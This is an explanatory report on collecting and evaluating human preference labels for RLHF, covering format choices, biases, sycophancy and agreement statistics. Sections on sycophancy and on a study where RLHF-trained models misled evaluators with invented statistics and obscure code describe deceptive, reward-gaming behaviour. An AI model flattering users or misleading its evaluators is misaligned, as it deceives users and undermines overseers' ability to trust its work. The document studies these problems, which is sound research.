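The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible responses a labeller could give. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them can carry as much information as about 18.5 yes-or-no choices. That is about half of what 36 separate choices between pairs could carry, because some results in a ranking follow from others. If a labeller puts answer A above B and B above C, then A is also above C.

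Mistakes also come in groups. A labeller who misreads the best of nine stories and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong at once. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to resemble each other. They estimate how many independent answers the data is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between them. As a rough guide, if the errors in one ranking had a correlation of 0.2, its 36 pairs would be worth 4.5 independent ones, and the six pairs from a ranking of four would be worth three.

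When Ouyang and colleagues trained on these rankings, they divided each ranking's loss by its number of pairs. Without that division, a prompt with nine answers would have counted six times as much as one with four. Keeping a ranking's pairs together prevented overfitting. It also saved computing time, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

Most later projects have used pairs, according to Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. Pairs suit long answers because few people can keep nine essays in mind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied answers from five sources in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, but showed labellers only two at a time because they expected five to overload them.

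### Choosing or scoring

Ziegler and colleagues originally asked labellers to score each answer from 1 to 10, which can show how good an answer is as well as which one is better. They gave this up partly because good labellers used the scale differently. One might give three summaries 4, 6 and 9 while another gave them 7, 8 and 9, so the researchers had to rescale the scores before comparing them. Another reason was that many scores fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, so a labeller who gave almost everything a 7 could look accurate enough to pass the quality checks.

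The scores also drifted. As the model improved, labellers got used to better summaries and became stricter. A summary that got an 8 in the first week might have got a 6 a month later, and the reward model would have received both scores for summaries of the same quality. Asking labellers to choose between two summaries avoids this because they apply the same standard to both. Experiments on artificial tasks also suggested that choices were almost as useful as scores.

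Choosing the best answer is hard when each has a different fault. One summary may leave out the writer's question, while another includes it but gets the writer's age wrong. Ziegler and colleagues themselves agreed on the best of four summaries only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Labellers who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real, and a reviewer can check a reported fault more easily than a choice between summaries. But a standard reward model can't learn from a written criticism until someone turns it into a choice or a score.

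Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the common belief that choices give more reliable data than scores. They took 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, each a conversation with two answers. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course judged the items in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and marked whether it was a little or much better. Two people judged each item.

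The two labellers gave the same verdict on 59% of items when they chose directly, and on 54% when the researchers derived verdicts from the scores. However, the scores led to fewer opposite verdicts (14% against 19%), because equal scores counted as ties. After correction for chance, agreement was almost identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct choices were of higher quality.

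A labeller's direct choice between responses matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, although most of the mismatches involved a tie. The items that strongly divided labellers in one format were mostly different from those that divided them in the other. Some of the disagreement in a dataset therefore comes from the question format, so a project shouldn't assume that a disputed item is ambiguous in itself.

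This study suggests that scores can work in a short evaluation, but it doesn't undermine Ziegler and colleagues' decision. The students each judged 40 conversations from a fixed set, so they had no improving model to get used to and little reason to cheat the scale. A project can also combine the formats. Hosking and colleagues showed two answers side by side but asked for a score for each, following earlier research in which this kind of arrangement gave the best agreement. In InstructGPT's final evaluation, labellers gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Most of the faults covered by those questions were too rare to reveal significant differences between models.

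### Ties, strength of preference and order

Dsouza and Kovatchev's labellers had no clear preference in 20% of their judgements, called one answer a little better in 44%, and called one much better in 36%. Without the option of a tie, they would have had to invent a preference in that 20%, and irrelevant features influence a choice most when labellers have little else to base it on.

Suppose a labeller chooses the longer of two answers with probability σ(d + 0.5), where d is the longer answer's real advantage in quality and 0.5 is a bias towards length. If the longer answer is much better, with d = 2, the bias raises its chance of being chosen from 88% to 92%. If the two are equally good, the bias raises that chance from 50% to 62%. Forced choices between similar answers therefore add a good deal of bias to the data. But if labellers can mark a tie, they may use it to avoid difficult comparisons.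 Survey researchers have the same worry about offering "don't know" as an answer.

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers use a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. People differ in how readily they express confidence, so the researchers found a separate threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time. They used only these confident labels when choosing between finished reward models. For training, they found that less confident labels were less useful but still better to include than to leave out. Strength of preference is therefore worth recording, even when weak preferences are kept for training.

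The position of the answers also affects labellers' choices. Surveys have long shown that people tend to favour options near the top of a list. If 55% of labellers pick the left-hand answer when two are equally good, a new model whose answers always appear on the left will seem better than it is. Ziegler and colleagues randomised the order in their final evaluations, which makes the effect cancel out over many comparisons, although it may still influence individual labels.

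Labellers can choose one position more often without being biased, because the answers shown there may be better. Dsouza and Kovatchev's labellers preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. When labellers scored answers individually, 23% of the first answers received the top score, compared with 16% of the second, and the researchers concluded that the first answers were better. A more direct test of bias is to show labellers some pairs again with the sides swapped and count how often they choose the same side instead of the same answer.

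Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones, another effect familiar from surveys. Hosking and colleagues found signs of such priming in their data. They also had labellers check answers for specific errors, and sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a completely different prompt. Labellers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that labellers quickly form an overall impression that affects their other judgments. Asking about accuracy and relevance separately may therefore not produce independent judgments.

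### Judging an answer before seeing the source

Stiennon and colleagues added a step they called a "naive interpretation". Before seeing the Reddit post, labellers read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. They then read the post and compared the summaries.

One human-written summary in Stiennon and colleagues' data begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". The writer had once had a girlfriend for three years without ever going on a date, and this was his first date of any kind. Someone who read only that line would probably think he had just left a long relationship and was dating again. A labeller who had read the post first might fill in the missing facts without noticing and consider the summary clear. Stiennon and colleagues found that having labellers read the summary before the post helped expose such ambiguities, though they give no figures. It could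 also help with other texts whose readers won't have the source, such as directions or an email to a colleague.

Labellers could also explain their decisions in writing on the project's website. These explanations can reveal that a labeller misread the prompt or relied on a false statement. They are less useful for finding biases, because people don't always know what influenced them. Hosking and colleagues doubt that such introspection would fully reveal these biases.

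### Why more labels don't remove every error

Majority voting helps only where most labellers are right, so the mistakes they share limit how much it can improve the labels. In the Reddit project, on comparisons that several people had judged, single labels agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. The majority would have agreed 81% of the time if each labeller had independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every item.

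Errors in the researchers' own choices may explain some of the shortfall. Another likely cause is that labellers tended to make mistakes on the same items. Suppose they were right 85% of the time on three-quarters of the comparisons, but only 33% of the time on the rest. A single label would then be right 72% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 77% of the time. Both figures match the real data. With 100 labels per item, the majority would be right only 75% of the time, because it would almost always pick the worse summary in the difficult quarter. Other combinations of these numbers would also fit the data.

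A shared shortcut may explain why the labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' project liked summaries that copied the original. The resulting model copied 71% of its sentences about Reddit posts, and 98% of those about news articles, whole from the original. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They even preferred the first three sentences of the original to the human summaries by similar margins. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copying because it was a fast way to check accuracy. Each verdict was the majority view of three people, so voting had not removed the problem.

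### Longer and more confident answers

Training on comparisons often makes a model's answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this by using only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, but their models still learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to human ones fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. Differences in length explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only on demonstrations.

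One way to make such a correction is to fit a formula to the comparisons:

P(A preferred) = σ(q + b × log(length of A / length of B))

Here b measures the effect of length, and q is the advantage that remains when two answers are equally long. If b is 0.5, an answer wins 59% of the time against an equally good one half as long. The correction can go too far, because a longer summary may be better for including more of the post, and the formula counts that benefit as bias. A project should therefore decide how long it wants answers to be, put that in the instructions, and use the correction to check whether labellers are following them.

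Hosking and colleagues showed that confident wording affects judgements of fact. They recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific. Some scored answers for overall quality, and others checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. False statements and changes to information in the user's request lowered it much less.

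The researchers then instructed models to answer either authoritatively or "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". They collected 7,200 judgements on 1,500 answers from labellers who had not seen these instructions. They carefully checked 300 examples of each error type themselves, because the change in tone could have changed the number of real mistakes.

Labellers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The labellers also thought hesitant answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Across all answers, ratings for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68.

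These labellers were paying attention. In the first part of the study, they gave the lower score to an answer written for another prompt more than 97% of the time, and they agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors. A project that relied on such checks would have judged their work acceptable. The researchers supplied the expert judgements themselves and acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased, which weakens the evidence.

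Hosking and colleagues also suggest that RLHF makes models sound more confident. At the same level of quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command, which learned from preference scores by a different method. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differed in many other ways and all three researchers had ties to Cohere.

### Answers that agree with the user

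Labellers may also reward a model for agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to labellers' choices:

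P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer labellers preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Labellers also tended to prefer truthful answers. In a separate test, people usually, but not reliably, preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake to a well-written one that confirmed it.

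A small preference can still have a large effect after training. If a flattering answer wins 56% of comparisons against an otherwise equal one, the reward model will score it about 0.24 higher. Stiennon and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the original model at 0.05 times the logarithm of the change in probability. At that setting, the extra reward outweighs the penalty until the flattering answer's probability relative to the other answer has risen about 120-fold (0.05 × log 120 ≈ 0.24). In practice, training stops well before that point, and other features also affect which answers become more likely. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2 to select answers or train a model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

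*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a newer study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, gives a more mixed picture. Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, the researchers had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer supported it. In tests, this grader matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three datasets. In Anthropic's, crowd workers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, users voted between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose from four answers.

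The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Unsound claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data came from cases where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the general claim that labellers teach models to flatter. But in the Chatbot Arena data, the preference for agreement with unsound moral claims is large. For example, a person who writes that they were right to read their partner's messages may well vote for the answer that takes their side.

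Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the role given to labellers partly explains the differences. This is plausible, because someone voting on answers to their own question has more reason to enjoy being agreed with than someone judging answers for a study of values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role.

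The researchers recommend separately checking the comparisons in which the user is wrong, and reweighting them if labellers favoured answers that agree with the user. A project could also test its own labellers by showing one group a prompt with the user's opinion and another group the same prompt without it. If the opinion changes which answer labellers prefer, they are responding to more than answer quality.

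### Can models learn to mislead labellers?

A model trained to please labellers might become better at hiding its mistakes from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened in two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people hired on Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

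For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The story models learned from one of two reward models, and the programming model received a reward for passing two simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
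| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazy. Their comments help explain what happened. When the model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, one evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing others.

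In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models for the story task never received the story. The model answering the questions received such a short extract that in about 86 to 88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. It could therefore still learn to sound convincing while having little chance of learning to answer correctly.

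The critics then repeated the version of the story task based on Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model, the full stories and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it hadn't improved in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the other version of the story task, the programming experiment or the tests with human evaluators, but they note that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

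According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limiting the information was deliberate and realistic, because people checking a model's work often can't read everything either. This is true of some labelling projects, but the original paper doesn't mention that information was limited, and it presents the results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF, a conclusion they no longer support. The results with human evaluators still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way. The critics also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. A labelling project can reduce the risk by giving both its labellers and its reward model the material they need to check an answer.

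### Tools, experts and AI critiques

Labellers miss factual errors partly because checking takes longer than forming an impression. Tools can make checking faster. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* test, labels improved a reward model most when labellers could use search engines and strong language models. But the test measured the reward model's scores, not how many factual errors the labellers caught, and it didn't separate the effect of search from that of the language models.

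When labellers judge programs, a project can supply them with tests. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used to determine the right answer had about 34. A faulty program that fails on 10% of inputs will pass three randomly chosen tests 73% of the time, but will pass 34 only 3% of the time. Real faults often appear only with unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number, so a good set of tests should include these.

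Experts know more, but they also need time. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. The reference answers for the story task came from three to five readers who had no time limit. The experiment didn't vary skill or time, so it can't show which matters more. But a project that hires specialists and gives them three minutes per answer may waste much of what it pays for. It would do better to send them only the answers that contain important factual claims and leave questions of tone to generalists.

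A project can also give labellers an AI-written critique that points out possible faults in each answer. Wen and colleagues list several forms of AI help for evaluators, including critiques, generated test cases and debates between models. They observe that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which labellers most need help with.

AI help can also mislead. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and others in which people relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. In the story experiment, the model similarly gave evaluators an argument for why its answer was correct. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers that came with such an argument.

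Suppose that 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and that a labeller working alone catches ten of these and rejects no sound answers. An AI critic flags 16 of the 20 faulty answers but also 16 of the 80 sound ones. A labeller who accepts every criticism will catch 16 errors and reject 16 sound answers. A labeller who checks each criticism and judges three-quarters of them correctly will catch 12 of the flagged errors and reject four sound answers. If that labeller also stops looking for errors the critic missed, they will catch only two more errors than they would alone, while rejecting four more sound answers.

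Critiques are most useful when labellers can check them quickly. "The third paragraph gives the wrong year, and this page has the right one" is better than a general warning that the answer may be inaccurate. Before adopting a critic, a project can test it on answers with known errors. Labellers record a verdict on each answer, read the critique, and then record a second verdict. If they correct 12 wrong verdicts but change nine right ones to wrong, they are following the critic more than checking it.

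## Measuring how far labellers agree

A project can measure how consistently labellers apply its instructions by having two or more of them judge the same items. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single labeller, but drew 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to compare labellers with one another. The agreement rate depends on how the project counts agreement, which items it picks and how it handles ties, so published rates are rarely directly comparable.

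### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It is easy to understand but can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two labellers check 1,000 answers for harmful content. Each flags 50, and 20 of the answers are flagged by both. Their percentage agreement is 94%, even though both flagged only 20 of the 80 answers that at least one of them flagged.

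| | Second labeller flags | Second labeller doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller flags | 20 | 30 |
| First labeller doesn't flag | 30 | 920 |

Two labellers can agree on 940 of 1,000 answers, or 94%, even though when one flags an answer as harmful, the other flags it only 40% of the time. Nearly all their agreement is on answers that neither flagged, and two people who hardly read the answers could also agree that most of those were harmless.

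Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that guessing would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 share a formula that corrects observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

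For Cohen's kappa, expected agreement is how often the two people would agree if each flagged their usual 5% of answers at random. Both would flag an answer 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, and neither would flag it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which adds up to 0.905. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.37 here, because its estimate of chance agreement is almost the same. It bases that estimate on everyone's pooled labels instead of a separate rate for each person, so it works with any number of labellers, even if they judged different items. On a numerical scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

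Gwet's AC1 is 0.93. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that people guess only on hard items, and are then equally likely to choose either label. AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers flagged. This share is 100% if people flag half the answers and 19% if they flag one in twenty. Half of guesses match by luck, so with 19% guesses the expected agreement is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095).

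Kappa (0.37) and AC1 (0.93) differ only because they estimate chance agreement differently, at 0.905 and 0.095, and either estimate can mislead. If two people each flagged 50 answers at random, they would both flag the same two or three. Kappa would be about 0, but AC1 would still be 0.90, so a high AC1 is weak evidence that labellers can find harmful answers.

Kappa, by contrast, can be low when one label is rare, even if the labellers are as accurate as before. Suppose two labellers, working independently, each judge 97% of harmful answers and 97% of harmless answers correctly. Their kappa is 0.88 if half the answers are harmful, but 0.37 if only 2% are. The lower figure does reflect a real problem, since about 60% of the answers they flag as harmful are now harmless, but it doesn't mean that the labellers have become careless.

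When labellers compare two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa, alpha and AC1 all equal twice the percentage agreement minus one. The plain percentage is therefore enough. Kappa suits two people who sorted the same items into categories, and a weighted version handles ordered scales. Alpha is usually better when different people judge different items. AC1 can be useful for measuring overall consistency when one label dominates. But if a label such as "harmful" is rare, the team should also report kappa or alpha, and how often a second labeller confirms that label.

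### Published agreement rates

Excluding ties can change an agreement rate by more than ten percentage points. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where labellers could mark a tie, two labellers gave the same verdict on 59% of items and opposite verdicts on 19%. On the other 22%, only one of them marked a tie. Ties made up 20% of all judgements, so both labellers must have marked a tie on about 9% of items and preferred the same answer on about 50%. Dropping every item with a tie would have raised the agreement rate from 59% to 50/69, or 72%.

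The table corrects several published agreement rates for chance. It assumes chance agreement of 50% for a choice between two answers and 25% for picking the best of four. For Dsouza and Kovatchev, it calculates chance agreement from how often people gave each of the three verdicts.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement | By chance | Corrected | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations, 2019 | Labellers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 | Not allowed |
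| Story continuations, 2019 | Researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 | Not allowed |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Labellers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 | Not allowed |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 | Not allowed |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 | Left out |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers and researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 | Left out |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 | Left out |
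| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 | Not stated with the figure |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened outside labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 | Not stated with the figure |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowd workers and researchers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 | Weakest preferences left out |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Students | 59% | 36% | 0.36 | Counted as a third verdict |

The 2019 figures come from Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper is inconsistent about what they measure. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers. The more detailed table in the appendix gives those figures as the agreement between pairs of labellers, and lists 44% and 38% for researchers with labellers.

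After correction for chance, agreement among researchers was similar in OpenAI's two summary projects, at 0.48 and 0.46. The labellers' agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first project to 0.44 in the second. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' view that training and regular contact with labellers improved the data, although they also changed the task from choosing the best of four summaries to choosing the better of two.

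InstructGPT's unscreened labellers agreed with each other more often than those who had passed a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why. The unscreened labellers produced no training data, so they may have judged pairs that differed more clearly. The figures provide no evidence that screening raised agreement among labellers.

Anthropic's low agreement figure, which the company itself called poor, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper describes a deliberately light process. Crowd workers mostly used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and the researchers checked how well they wrote rather than whether they chose the same answers. The researchers hoped that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

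Agreement isn't clearly higher in newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Both figures account for ties and strength of preference, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. In the Safe RLHF project, Dai and colleagues got a corrected agreement of 0.38 for separate judgements of helpfulness and 0.23 for overall verdicts.

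The choice of comparisons can affect agreement as much as the choice of labellers. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a summary written by a person and one from an earlier model set to vary its wording a lot. Anthropic's researchers found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers were good. Agreement may therefore fall as a model improves, even if the labellers are just as careful. A project that tracks agreement over time should keep a fixed set of comparisons to measure it on.

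### What an agreement rate implies

When labellers agree with each other 72.6% of the time, the limit on how often a reward model could agree with them is usually higher. Two labellers can disagree because either one made a mistake, but a perfect reward model would disagree with a labeller only when the labeller made one.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeller independently finds it with probability p. Two labellers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

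agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72.6% gives a probability of about 0.84 that a labeller picks the right answer. A reward model that always chose the right answer would therefore match a labeller about 84% of the time.

Assuming that all comparisons are equally hard gives the most favourable case. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 45% of comparisons and the rest are toss-ups. Two labellers would still agree 72.6% of the time, but no model could correctly predict a labeller's choice on the toss-ups more than half the time.

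| | All comparisons equally hard | 45% clear, 55% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Best possible reward model matches a labeller | 84% | 73% |
| Five labellers split three to two | 19% of items | 34% of items |

InstructGPT's reward model predicted its training labellers' choices 72.4% of the time. That is either 11 points below the highest accuracy possible or almost equal to it, depending on which case is closer to the truth. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, but five labels on each of a few hundred comparisons could be, as the last row shows.

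The same model of independent errors predicts how much three labels improve on one. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives p of about 0.83. Single labels also matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, so the researchers' accuracy would be 0.83 too. The majority of three labellers would be right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

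and would match a researcher when both were right or both were wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. The earlier estimate of 81% was higher because it treated the researchers as always right.

The calculation assumes that each comparison has one right answer, that all comparisons are equally hard, and that everyone is equally accurate and makes errors independently. The close match doesn't prove these assumptions, because the prediction can also be 77% if labellers usually misjudge the same quarter of the comparisons, as the earlier example showed. With very many labels per comparison, the majority would match the researchers 83% of the time if errors were independent, but only 75% of the time if labellers shared them.

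The figures would also be the same if nobody made any mistakes, but 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary and 17% the other. In that case, p would measure how popular an answer is rather than how accurate people are, and a majority vote would hide the minority's preference instead of correcting errors.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make their average useless. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, with about nine ratings per comment. Alpha was only 0.29, yet the average ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with scores from an earlier study. A standard formula from psychological testing helps explain this:

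reliability of an average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

where k is the number of ratings. With 8.7 ratings per comment and an alpha of 0.29, the result is about 0.78. Two separate groups of that size would therefore produce fairly similar averages, provided that people's deviations from the average were independent.

### Why labellers disagree

Labellers may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they understood the request differently, or because they like different things. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They looked for pairs on which labellers preferred different answers and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some labellers strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

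The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The table shows how common the main causes were.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
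| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. One answer discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Refusals also caused disputes, including over which of two refusals was better.

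Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence supports this, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers instead of asking the labellers. Someone who prefers a longer answer may like detail, or may be using length as a quick sign of quality. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Factual errors are easy to miss, so more of the disagreements could involve a mistake than the table indicates.

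A project can use a sample of disputed items to test why its labellers disagree. It first tells them what the user meant, then points out any factual errors, and asks for a new choice after each step. Labellers who change their choice after the first step had misunderstood the request, and those who change it after the second had missed an error. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be a matter of taste. In the Reddit project, researchers agreed on about 65 to 80% of comparisons when they judged alone and about 95% after discussing them. This suggests that few of their disagreements were firm differences of taste, although people may also give way to each other in a discussion.

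How a project should respond to disagreement between labellers depends on the cause. If a labeller made a mistake, the project can correct it. If the request was unclear, the project can rewrite it or collect answers to each reading of it. If the labellers differ in taste, the response depends on the role the project has given them.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice didn't solve this. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did better. It scored 0.16 higher than the standard models at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

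### Agreement is not validity

Labels are valid if they measure what the project wants to know. Labellers can agree and still all measure something else, as when OpenAI's early labellers rewarded summaries for copying. Anthropic told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Adding more workers with the same habit would have raised confidence in the wrong choice.

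A reward model's mistakes can be hard to see in its overall score. Anthropic tested its reward model on comparisons designed to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. But in the three mistakes it made with great confidence, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

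Training can produce high agreement on almost any standard. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers sorted chatbot conversations by the human values they expressed, such as empathy or the search for information. After several rounds of discussion and practice, the five independently labelled the same 200 items and reached an alpha of 0.85. This shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but not whether the categories are the right ones.

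Agreement with a reference answer has the same limitation. Pei and Jurgens also had crowd workers answer questions about short passages, then checked 50 cases where the workers' answers differed from the reference. In eight, the workers had found the right answer and the reference was wrong.

### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labellers have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw partly on work from the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with unfamiliar questions and questions of value.

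PRISM is a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. A search for repeated items found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

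Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, to people having no real preference. They thought people had formed another 14 of the judgements on the spot. The neutral answer, for example, could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four to inattention or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These explanations are interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the people why their scores had changed. The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their estimates for similar items in PRISM range from 20% to 55%, depending on how widely they searched for pairs.

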